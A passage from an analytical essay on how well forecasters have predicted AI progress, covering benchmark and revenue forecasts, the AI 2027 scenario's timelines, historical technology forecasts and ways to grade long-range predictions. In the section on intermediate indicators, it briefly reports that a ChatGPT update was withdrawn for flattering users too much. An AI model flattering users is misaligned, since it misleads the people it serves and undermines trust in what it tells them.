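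Todd, a panel member, writes that he forecast 32% for the end of 2026. But LEAP asked about the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030, so he probably means 2025. If so, his forecast was about nine percentage points too low, much like the median expert's.

The forecasts for hard programming problems became outdated even faster. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP asked participants to forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%.

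Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025. The Institute's figure is better documented, because the Institute names both the model and the problem set. A reader of its post noted that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five (33%). A score of 53% on that set would mean eight solved, so the two figures could differ by just three problems. They may also refer to different models or problem sets. By either figure, AI had exceeded the forecast for 2026 before the year began. But with only 15 problems, a score of 33% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

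LEAP's panelists also forecast METR's 80% time horizon (the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time) for the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. The Forecasting Research Institute says that METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May. Todd dates this result to April, perhaps because he counts from the model's release rather than METR's publication. The result exceeded the public's median forecast of three hours, which Todd describes as what most people expected, but it did not exceed the slightly longer forecasts of the experts and superforecasters. Todd himself forecast six hours.

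The panel's forecast for the Millennium Prize Problems may also prove too cautious. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), based on answers from August and September 2025, the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one of the problems by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. Todd gave 7% for 2027. If mathematicians accept OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in time, the Brier scores for the 2027 forecasts will be 0.81 for the median expert and 0.86 for Todd. Some panelists gave low odds because of the prize's two-year waiting period, which has little to do with AI's capabilities.

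### Revenue, work and public opinion

Forecasters clearly underestimated how fast the AI companies' revenue would grow. The median forecast in the AI Digest survey was about half the actual figure of $30.4 billion. An outdated baseline explains some of the error. AI Digest gave respondents a baseline of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast also implied only 3.4-fold growth, while revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Even from the correct baseline, 3.4-fold growth would have given only about $22 billion.

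Forecasts were again too low the following year. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

LEAP's experts appear to have forecast too little AI use at work but too much growth in it. Their median forecast was that generative AI would assist with 4% of American work hours by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the result at 5.7%. LEAP had told them that the figure for 2024 was 2%, so they expected use to double. The economists who made the 2024 estimate later revised it to about 4.1%, which means that use grew by about 40%. If the experts had seen the revised figure and still expected use to double, they would have forecast about 8%, which would have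 been too high.

Public concern about technology rose much less than the AI Digest respondents expected. Some had thought that job losses and worries about AI safety would make technology a major political issue within the year. Todd also notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and that none have appeared. That forecast was correct but easy to get right, since large economic changes within a year or two are rare. Harder forecasts, such as those for growth up to 2029 by the economists in Karger and colleagues' study, can't be checked yet.

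### Company leaders and the AI 2027 scenario

Leaders of AI companies, by contrast, have tended to predict progress too soon. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within about six months. Later that year, one LEAP panelist called the forecast "a fantastic dud". In January 2025 Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that his company was close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and might do so within a year or a year and a half. The longer of those periods ended in July 2026, two months before OpenAI announced its proof.

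Todd suggests that someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done quite well. This may be a useful rough correction, but it's a generous test, because many predictions would come true if given up to three times the stated period. Leaders also rarely attach probabilities to their statements, so nobody can score them. Their main prediction, that human-level or superhuman AI will arrive between 2026 and 2029, can't yet be judged in full.

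*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is easier to check because it contains dates and figures. It describes how AI that automates AI research could lead to superhuman systems within a few years. Its authors first estimated that actual progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. At that pace, progress in the 16 months since publication roughly equaled the progress in the scenario's first 11 to 14 months.

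The authors were grading themselves, and a single figure for pace doesn't show the large differences between subjects. According to Todd, the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The scenario also described the course of events the authors thought single most likely, which ran faster than their median forecasts. They could therefore still have been well calibrated if actual progress fell slightly behind it.

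In the August update, the authors forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their median dates were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. One of their simpler methods starts from how much AI already speeds up coding:

Months to go = doubling time × log₂((required speed-up − 1) ÷ (current speed-up − 1))

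Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain over their unaided speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would need a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which would take 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1), or about 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. A METR study had measured speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR thought these figures were too low because people who found AI most useful were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would make the date about a year later.

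Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that perhaps 80% of this acceleration was due to AI. From these estimates, the forecasters calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher, able to replace a company's entire human research staff, to arrive in 2027, whereas in August the most bullish of them had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

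The new dates are forecasts, so they cannot show that the old ones were wrong. The acceleration could be evidence against the August model, but METR said it would not be surprised by a figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If the true figure were 1.3, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2-fold, and the model's error would be much smaller. In a study published by METR (2025), experts and superforecasters had given median probabilities of 20.5% and 18%, respectively, for a three-fold acceleration, even on the assumption that AI was outperforming human researchers on month-long projects.

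### Which groups did best?

The question that came closest to being shared by several groups was about the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025, which turned out to be 40.7%. The median forecast was 40% among AI Digest's self-selected readers, 31% among LEAP's experts and 27% among the public. LEAP's superforecasters and experts gave similar answers. The latest estimate on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, from 22 forecasters, was 42.4%. AI Digest's readers did better than LEAP's experts even though they answered about half a year earlier, perhaps because more of them already expected rapid progress. But AI Digest told most of its readers that the current score was 24%, while LEAP told its panelists it was 19%, so the two groups started from different information.

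In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmarks than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference was small enough to be chance (p = 0.39). The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that three of its staff, including Kokotajlo, came 10th, 16th and 41st of 413. These are strong results, especially as Kokotajlo made his forecasts before o3 appeared. He did worst on RE-Bench, where he expected more progress than occurred.

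Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. The 2022 tournament supports this for superforecasters, who gave lower probabilities than experts to all four AI outcomes. But by April 2026, LEAP's superforecasters expected faster progress on METR's tasks than its experts did. So superforecasters may have been too cautious about AI at first and have since corrected for it.

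### Why were the benchmark forecasts too low?

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to appreciate that equal steps of progress don't produce equal gains in score.

The second point is easiest to see with log-odds, a scale on which scores near 0% or 100% are spread further apart:

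Log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

When the share of problems solved rises from 2% to 4%, the odds of success multiply by about 2.04, as they do when it rises from 10% to 18.5%. If a benchmark score has just risen from 2% to 4% and four more steps of equal size follow, someone who measures the steps in percentage points will expect a score of 12%, while someone who uses log-odds will expect 42%.

Thinking in percentage points could therefore explain large errors on benchmarks that start near zero, such as MATH in 2021, but it can't explain much of the FrontierMath surprise. The next table compares the monthly pace of progress that LEAP's experts expected with the actual pace, on both scales.

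| Period | Change in score | Percentage points per month | Log-odds per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to December 2025, expected | 19% to 31% | 1.4 | 0.08 |
| April to December 2025, actual | 19% to 40.7% | 2.6 | 0.13 |
| 2026 and 2027, expected | 31% to 55% | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| 2028 to 2030, expected | 55% to 75% | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| January to September 2026, actual | 40.7% to 94% | 6.3 | 0.37 |

At the end of 2025, a forecaster who assumed that year's actual pace would continue would have predicted a score of 62% for September 2026 by extrapolating in percentage points, or 67% by extrapolating in log-odds. Both are far below the actual 94%, so progress sped up again in 2026, unless corrections to the benchmark account for much of the rise.

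The table fits Todd's other explanation better. On either scale, the experts expected progress to slow in each successive period, and some experts with low forecasts wrote that the fastest progress was already over. But the acceleration of 2024 can't explain why forecasters were wrong in 2021 and 2022. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, but when LEAP asked about LiveCodeBench Pro in November and December of that year, he forecast only 23% for the end of 2026.

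Outdated baselines may also have made forecasts too low. LEAP told its panelists that the best FrontierMath score was 19%, and the median expert expected it to rise by 12 percentage points by the end of 2025. By August the best score had already reached 29%. Adding 12 points to that would have given 41%, almost exactly the actual result. Some experts might have expected a smaller gain had they known that part of it had already happened. Still, organisers could easily reduce this kind of error by updating the figures while a survey is open.

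### Was everyone really too slow?

A tally of forecasts that AI has already beaten will always make forecasters look too cautious. The best score on a benchmark never falls, so a forecast for the end of 2030 can prove too low years early, but it can't prove too high until the end of 2030. Suppose forecasters make ten good median forecasts for 2030, five of which will turn out too low and five too high. By 2026 AI might have passed two of them, and a tally would show two underestimates and no overestimates. Several of the misses that Todd describes, including LiveCodeBench Pro and revenue at the end of 2026, were likewise recorded before the forecast date.

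Questions about when something will happen have the same problem, because they resolve sooner if the event happens early. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) had clear outcomes for 69 of 111 questions by June 2023, with horizons from six months to more than six years. An earlier set of AI predictions on Metaculus had shown weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters expected too much progress.

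All seven numerical questions in the AI Digest survey ran to their deadline, and five outcomes were above the median forecast, two of them only just. If the questions were independent and each outcome was equally likely to fall above or below the median, at least five of the seven would be above it about 23% of the time. This is weak evidence that the forecasts were too cautious, and the respondents were unusually bullish. LEAP's experts were less bullish, and their FrontierMath forecast for 2027 has already proved too low, with months still remaining.

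The choice of subject also affects how accurate forecasters appear. People build benchmarks for tasks that AI is starting to learn, and companies then work to raise their scores. Benchmark scores, like the 2016 milestones, aren't independent, so five low forecasts may reflect a single underestimate. Few of the recent questions concern robots, and several of the 2016 forecasts about robots were too early. A fairer test would fix the list of questions in advance, include laundry and warehouse work alongside mathematics and code, and count each forecast only after its date had passed.

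## Can forecasts ten to twenty-five years ahead be trusted?

Most AI forecasts that can be checked so far extended no more than ten years ahead. The Radar and the HLMI surveys extend 25 years or more, and their longest forecasts can't be checked until mid-century. Other fields have older records, because governments and companies have published long-range technology forecasts since the 1960s.

### Technology forecasts that have come due

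Japan has one of the longest records of such forecasts. NISTEP asked specialists whether the topics in its national surveys from the 1970s onwards had been realised. They judged that roughly 70% had been, but this includes topics that were only partly realised. Fewer than a third of the topics in the first survey, from 1971, had been fully realised.

How partial realisation is counted can therefore decide whether the record looks good or bad. Suppose 30 out of 100 topics came true in full, 40 in part and 30 not at all. The hit rate is 70% if a partial success counts as a success, 50% if it counts as half, and 30% if it counts as a failure. None of these figures measures timing, since a topic that respondents expected in 1985 counts as realised even if it arrived in 1999. The hit rate is also weak evidence of skill unless someone estimates how many topics an uninformed guesser would have got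 right.

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright reviewed the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). A panel judged that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived in time, but about 80% of those in computers and communications had. Albright attributed the difference to steady trends in the underlying technology, such as the falling cost of computing.

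Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) found a similar difference in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They asked experts to assess 1990s forecasts of military technology in 2020. The experts rated overall accuracy as quite high, and forecasts about acquiring and processing information were much more accurate than those about physical effects. Armies pay for much of the technology they expect, so some of these forecasts may have come true partly because they were made.

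These results are mildly encouraging for AI, which is an information technology. But the successful forecasts often extended a trend that was already visible, such as the falling price of chips. No such trend supports a forecast that world-modelling will need a new kind of architecture and will get one in about ten years. Embodied AI also needs motors, sensors and hands, which may improve at a different pace from the software.

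*An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts*, by Shannon Fye and colleagues (2013), is the broadest comparison of methods. Of the nine attributes of past forecasts it examined, only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods and when they looked less far ahead. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts were about as likely to be too early as too late, so there is no simple correction, such as doubling every date.

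If this pattern holds for AI research areas, the expert workshops behind the Radar are better suited to identifying advances than to predicting when they will happen. The pattern would also explain why a hit rate like Japan's, which doesn't account for timing, can look respectable.

In *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), a review for the funder Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser concluded that past exercises could teach him little about how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be. Many forecasts were too imprecise to judge, and the information needed to check the precise ones was sometimes missing. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities and usually had little incentive to be accurate. In most cases he also had no simple baseline for comparison, so he couldn't tell whether a correct forecast had been difficult to make.

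His conclusion means that the published hit rates come from the minority of forecasts that someone could grade, often after deciding what the forecaster had meant. That minority may not be typical, because a precise forecast is easier to grade but also easier to get wrong. The conclusion doesn't mean that long-range forecasts are usually wrong.

### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

A common objection to long AI forecasts is that experts have predicted human-level AI in about 20 years ever since the field began. Müller and Bostrom (2016) make a similar point in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, writing that predictions "tend to cluster around 'in 25 years or so'" no matter when the question is asked.

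The main evidence comes from Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012), who collected 257 AI predictions for *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and more than a third of the dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts and to those of earlier predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the predictions showed little sign of expertise. They found no support for the popular idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives.

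Someone might pick 20 years even without good evidence because it is soon enough to interest an audience but far enough away that nobody will check for a long time. Forecasts could also cluster around 20 years for other reasons.

One explanation for the clustering of published predictions is self-selection, because someone who thinks AI is a century away has less reason to publish a prediction. Polls show much less clustering. Müller and Bostrom reproduce the results of a vote at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary. The organisers asked for the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, three chose 11 to 25 years, 50 chose more than 50 years, and another 50 chose "never".

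The statements are also hard to interpret. "We will have AI by 2030" and "we won't have AI before 2030" contain the same year but express almost opposite views. AI Impacts later rechecked the collection and recorded the two kinds of statement separately, which it could do only because Armstrong and Sotala had made their data public.

A constant answer can also be reasonable. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year. Her median is then 20 years away today, and if nothing happens, it will still be 20 years away in 2046. Under her assumptions, the chance that AI fails to arrive for 60 years is:

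(1/2)^(60 ÷ 20) = 1/8

Even if she is right, a run of failures like this has a one-in-eight chance of happening, so it is only weak evidence against her. A better criticism is that she doesn't learn from the failures. If she was unsure of the yearly chance to begin with, she should lower her estimate after each decade without human-level AI, unless research progress gives her a reason to raise it again.

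The clustering is a reason to distrust dates that people volunteer in articles and interviews. It is much weaker evidence against survey forecasts. It is not evidence against the view that human-level AI is now close, because whether that view is right depends on what present systems can do.

Michie's 1973 poll is old enough to check against what happened. As Müller and Bostrom reproduce it, one respondent expected adult-level AI in ten years, 17 in 20 years, 19 in 50 years and 25 in more than 50. They label these figures as percentages, but the figures add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people. The 50 years ended in about 2022, when few researchers would have said that adult-level AI existed. If it did not exist and the figures are numbers of people, 37 of the 62 respondents were too optimistic and 25 were right. However, the 19 who said 50 years may have been off by only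 a few years, so their forecast may have been better than this count suggests.

### What became of the Müller and Bostrom survey

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited living AI authors. They defined HLMI as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". This definition is easier to meet than ESPAI's, which covers every task.

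| Group | Replies | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Müller and Bostrom's best-known figure, the overall median of 2040, is eight to ten years earlier than the median in three of their four groups. Participants in the conferences on artificial general intelligence, who had gathered because they wanted the field to aim for general AI, gave 42% of the replies. If Müller and Bostrom had given each group equal weight, the overall median would probably have been later. They also left the "never" answers out of the medians. These made up 16.5% of all answers for the 90% date,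 so the median of 2075 for that date is too early to summarize everyone's opinion.

The first of the overall dates, 2022, has passed without HLMI, as someone who gave it a 10% chance should have expected. The Brier score is (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01, but this is almost no evidence of how good the forecast was. A sceptic who had given HLMI a 1% chance gave the actual outcome a probability of 99%, compared with 90% for the median respondent, so the outcome favours the sceptic by a factor of only 1.1. The 50% date will be more informative, but it is still 14 years away.

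Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, and these answers can be checked sooner. Respondents could choose several approaches. Cognitive science came first, with 47.9%. Integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms from computational neuroscience each received 42.0%, ahead of artificial neural networks (39.6%), faster hardware (37.3%) and large datasets (35.5%). In the decade after the survey, most of the progress towards general AI came from large neural networks trained on fast hardware with enormous datasets. Fewer than 40% of respondents had chosen each of these three. HLMI may still need the approaches that respondents preferred, so their answers could yet prove right.

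Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave. Someone could therefore be right about the date but wrong about the approach. For a research funder, being wrong about the approach may be worse than being wrong about the date, because funders have to choose which approaches to support.

The survey's later questions will take even longer to check. Respondents gave a 75% chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within 30 years of HLMI. Those 30 years start only when HLMI exists, so if it arrives in 2040, they will end in 2070.

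### Do good short-range forecasters make good long-range ones?

If people who forecast the next two years well also forecast the next 25 well, organisers could identify good long-range forecasters now instead of waiting until 2050. The follow-up to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament seems a natural test of this. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on questions that had resolved by mid-2025 with their forecasts of catastrophe and extinction this century. It found no clear difference in short-range accuracy between people who had expected disaster and those who had not.

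Given this result, neither side in a dispute can claim that a better record proves it right about the long run. However, the result doesn't test whether accuracy carries over to long-range forecasts. That would require long-range outcomes, and the tournament's long-range questions run to 2100.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock et al., 2023) compares long-range forecasts with what happened. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists estimated the chances that various countries would acquire nuclear weapons or that their borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. The specialists were more accurate than the generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also declined faster with time for borders, where expertise had given no advantage at short range.

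That is the best available sign that short-range results help predict long-range ones. If specialists in a field can't beat generalists over five years, their 25-year forecasts deserve little more trust than generalists' forecasts. But the study covered only two subjects, which Tetlock and colleagues chose because they change slowly. In AI, the benchmark that defines a short-range question may be obsolete before a quarter of the long-range forecast period has passed.

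Even a good test could miss a real relationship, because luck affects both sets of scores:

Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of short-range scores × reliability of long-range scores)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects lasting skill rather than luck. If the true correlation were 0.5 and both reliabilities were 0.3, the observed correlation would be only 0.15. With 169 forecasters, as in the tournament, its standard error would be about 0.08, so the result would be of borderline statistical significance. Many of the forecasters would also have stopped responding by 2047.

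Skill at short-range forecasting may also carry over less well to long-range forecasts in AI. Following benchmarks closely helps with one-year forecasts, but a 25-year forecast depends more on whether investment continues, whether governments intervene, and whether present methods reach a limit. Someone who is overconfident about next year will probably be overconfident about 2050 too, so a poor short-range record is still a warning. When little else separates two forecasters, it makes sense to prefer the one with the better short-range record, but that record doesn't justify relying on the date they predict.

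### The first Radar's five-year entries

The Radar offers a medium-range test. GESDA launched it on 7 October 2021, so its first five-year entries fell due in October 2026. In its press release, GESDA (2021) announced that the Radar had identified 216 major breakthroughs. The number seems to follow from the format. By GESDA's account, the first edition had 18 topics, each with four sub-fields at three horizons:

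18 × 4 × 3 = 216

So the scientists probably produced the 216 breakthroughs by naming one for each sub-field at each horizon, rather than by finding breakthroughs first and then sorting them. That would make 72 of the entries five-year forecasts, four of them about advanced AI.

Anyone grading the 2021 forecasts needs their original wording, because GESDA treats the briefs as a "rolling description" of research. The topics' scientific moderators reviewed and updated all 18 briefs for the 2022 edition, and the statements in today's Radar look ahead from a later starting point.

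The press coverage includes at least one five-year forecast about AI. SWI swissinfo.ch's *Anticipating future technologies for humanity's well-being* reports the Radar's forecast that in five years AI "could uncover patterns in brain data that offer new insights into consciousness". This forecast may come from the Radar's topic on consciousness rather than the one on AI.

On a generous reading, this forecast had already come true when GESDA wrote it. In 2019 Jan Claassen and colleagues applied machine learning to electrical recordings from the brains of 104 unresponsive patients and found signs that 16 of them were trying to follow spoken commands. On a strict reading, an insight would have to help explain why people are conscious at all, and the forecast hasn't come true, since researchers still disagree about the basic theories. Even on that reading, the word "could" makes it hard to mark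 the forecast as a failure. The statement is best treated as too vague to score, though this judgement is based on a journalist's paraphrase.

A remark by GESDA's chairman, Peter Brabeck-Letmathe, also makes its claim to have anticipated conversational AI in 2021 seem less impressive. He told AFP, in an interview that The Local carried in 2024, that "AI was too fast" and was already almost on the market by the time GESDA had identified it. Both accounts can be true, but a year's notice is too short to negotiate an international agreement.

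The current edition's five-year entries on AI will be no easier to grade in 2030, because none of their about ten claims includes a number or a threshold. The next table lists five of the claims, with examples of how GESDA might have made them checkable.

| Five-year entry in the current edition | Difficulty for a grader | A version that someone could score |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread use of synthetic data to supplement limited datasets | Already common in 2025 | Developers of at least ten of the 20 most-used models report that most of their training data is synthetic |
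| New architectures that learn from smaller, more diverse datasets | One experimental model would be enough | A model trained on at most 100 million words matches the average ten-year-old on a fixed reading test |
| Models begin to synthesise truly novel data | No agreed test of "truly novel" | None that keeps the original meaning |
| Faster discovery in data-rich fields such as astronomy and genomics | No baseline for the speed of discovery | The median time from a telescope's alert to a confirmed classification is half what it was in 2025 |
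| More robust AI that displays causal reasoning | People disagree about what counts as displaying it | A model solves 90% of a secret set of new causal problems, including reworded versions |

The scorable versions are narrower than the original entries, so a diplomat might care less about them. GESDA could keep the broad entries for discussion and attach one scorable statement to each.

GESDA could also grade the 2021 entries itself. If three outside judges each spent half an hour on each of the 72 five-year entries, the work would take 108 hours in total. The independent committee that GESDA (2025) appointed to review the Radar's method would be well placed to ask for this. Even if the judges found that they couldn't grade most of the entries, knowing that would help the people who write the next edition.

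### Intermediate indicators with dates

The most direct way to avoid waiting 25 years to check a forecast is to also forecast earlier events that bear on the later one. Sarma and colleagues recommend supporting forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones, partly because the field has so few resolved forecasts for checking calibration.

An indicator is useful only if its outcome would change the long-range forecast. The two are linked by a rule of probability:

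P(L) = P(I) × P(L if I) + (1 − P(I)) × P(L if not I)

Here L is the long-range event and I is the indicator. Suppose a forecaster gives L a 40% chance of happening by 2045 and considers three possible indicators for 2030.

| Indicator | Chance of the indicator | Chance of L if it happens | Chance of L if it doesn't | Average change in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 20% | 20 points |
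| B | 50% | 42% | 38% | 2 points |
| C | 5% | 90% | 37% | 5 points |

Indicator C is the most dramatic, but it probably won't happen, and its absence would change little. Indicator A is much more useful. An organiser can ask for these conditional probabilities before choosing the questions, and discard any questions like B.

Good early indicators of whether long-range forecasts are right may be hard to find. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who were either sceptical or concerned about the danger AI poses to humanity. They searched for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring their views closer. Even the best questions were expected to remove only a small part of the disagreement, because much of it concerned what would happen after 2030.

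An indicator can have a date and still be too vague to check. The Computing Research Association's *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) sets milestones at 5, 10 and 15 years on the way to goals for 2040. One milestone, due in 2024, was that AI systems follow ethical guidelines when they knowingly try to persuade users. By then several companies had written rules against manipulation. But in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users too much, which suggests that having rules doesn't ensure that systems follow them. The milestone doesn't specify which guidelines apply, how often a system must follow them, or how to tell whether it is persuading "knowingly".

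The main difficulty with long-range indicators is maintaining them. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score so highly that further progress no longer shows. An indicator for 2036 should therefore describe a task and who will judge it, rather than name a benchmark. This also requires money to pay the judges in 2036.

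### Asking the same people again

Analysts can test a long-range forecast before its outcome is known by asking the same forecasters the same question repeatedly. A forecaster who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to predict which way she will change her mind. If she expects to raise her probability next year, she should raise it now. So if most members of a panel raise the same probability year after year, they have probably been reacting too slowly to the evidence, although a run of surprises could produce the same pattern.

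Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2021) developed a second test, in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. For someone who updates correctly, the following two quantities are equal on average:

Sum of squared changes in p = p₀ × (1 − p₀) − p₁ × (1 − p₁)

Here p₀ is the first probability and p₁ is the last. The right-hand side measures how much uncertainty has disappeared. Suppose a panellist gives HLMI by 2050 a probability of 30%, then 50%, 30%, 50% and 30%. The squared changes add up to 4 × 0.2² = 0.16, but she is as uncertain as when she began, so the right-hand side is zero. She has probably been overreacting to news. The rule holds only on average, so one person's answers are weak evidence of overreaction, but it would be good evidence if the squared changes consistently exceeded the drop in uncertainty across many people and questions.

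The test requires asking the same people more than once about the same event with a fixed deadline. ESPAI draws new respondents each time, so it can't show how individuals revise their views. Asking what will happen "within 25 years" wouldn't work either, because the deadline moves with each survey. LEAP could supply suitable data, but only until 2028.

A forecaster can pass the test and still be inaccurate. Someone who ignores all the evidence and answers 30% every year passes perfectly, because her forecast never changes and her uncertainty never falls.

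Keeping the panel together is difficult. LEAP started with 339 experts. If 10% of them left each year, about 24 would remain after 25 years, and they might be unusually enthusiastic about forecasting. Organisers can recruit replacements, but should then report changes among continuing members separately from changes in the whole panel.

### Fixed wording across editions

Keeping the wording fixed has already proved useful in ESPAI, where the shifts between surveys are easier to interpret than the dates themselves. Before ESPAI, the wording varied. Michie asked about "adult human level", the Dartmouth organisers about simulating every aspect of intelligence, and Müller and Bostrom about most professions. Müller and Bostrom hoped to allow comparisons with previous questionnaires, but they chose a new term, partly to avoid the associations of old ones. Because the wording differed, nobody can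 tell how much of the difference between their results and Michie's reflects a change of opinion.

The Radar's headings have changed even within a few months. In February 2022, a presentation by GESDA (2022) listed "space stewardship" and "complex systems for social enhancement" among its topics. The edition published later that year has "space resources" and "complex systems science", and puts the second under a new heading. Changes like these may make the Radar a better map of current research, but they interrupt the record that someone would need to grade its forecasts.

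Keeping the wording fixed leaves old mistakes and dated concepts in the survey. An organiser who has to change a question can limit the loss of comparability with earlier surveys by asking both versions in the same year, each to a random half of the respondents. Splitting the sample makes each half's average about 1.4 times (√2) as uncertain as the full sample's, which is less of a problem for a large survey than for a Radar topic with 20 respondents.

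### Publishing individual answers

Researchers need individual answers, not just published medians, to find out later who was right. Only five numbers survive from Michie's poll, so nobody can check whether the respondents who expected AI soonest shared an employer or a research approach. Adamczewski had the individual answers to ESPAI, so he could test different ways of combining the results. Individual answers also let Tetlock and colleagues compare specialists with generalists 25 years after some of the forecasts were made.

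To help assess long-range forecasts, the individual answers should include a code that links each person's forecasts across editions. Analysts could then calculate Brier scores for the early questions and see how the most accurate people answered the later ones.

This involves some loss of privacy. When a topic has 20 respondents, a country and job title may be enough to identify one of them, and a researcher may answer less frankly if a funder could learn that she thinks her own field has stalled. Organisers can remove those details from the public file and give the full version to an archive, with instructions to release it in 25 years. The archive also has to preserve the exact questions, the dates of the answers, and whatever respondents read beforehand.
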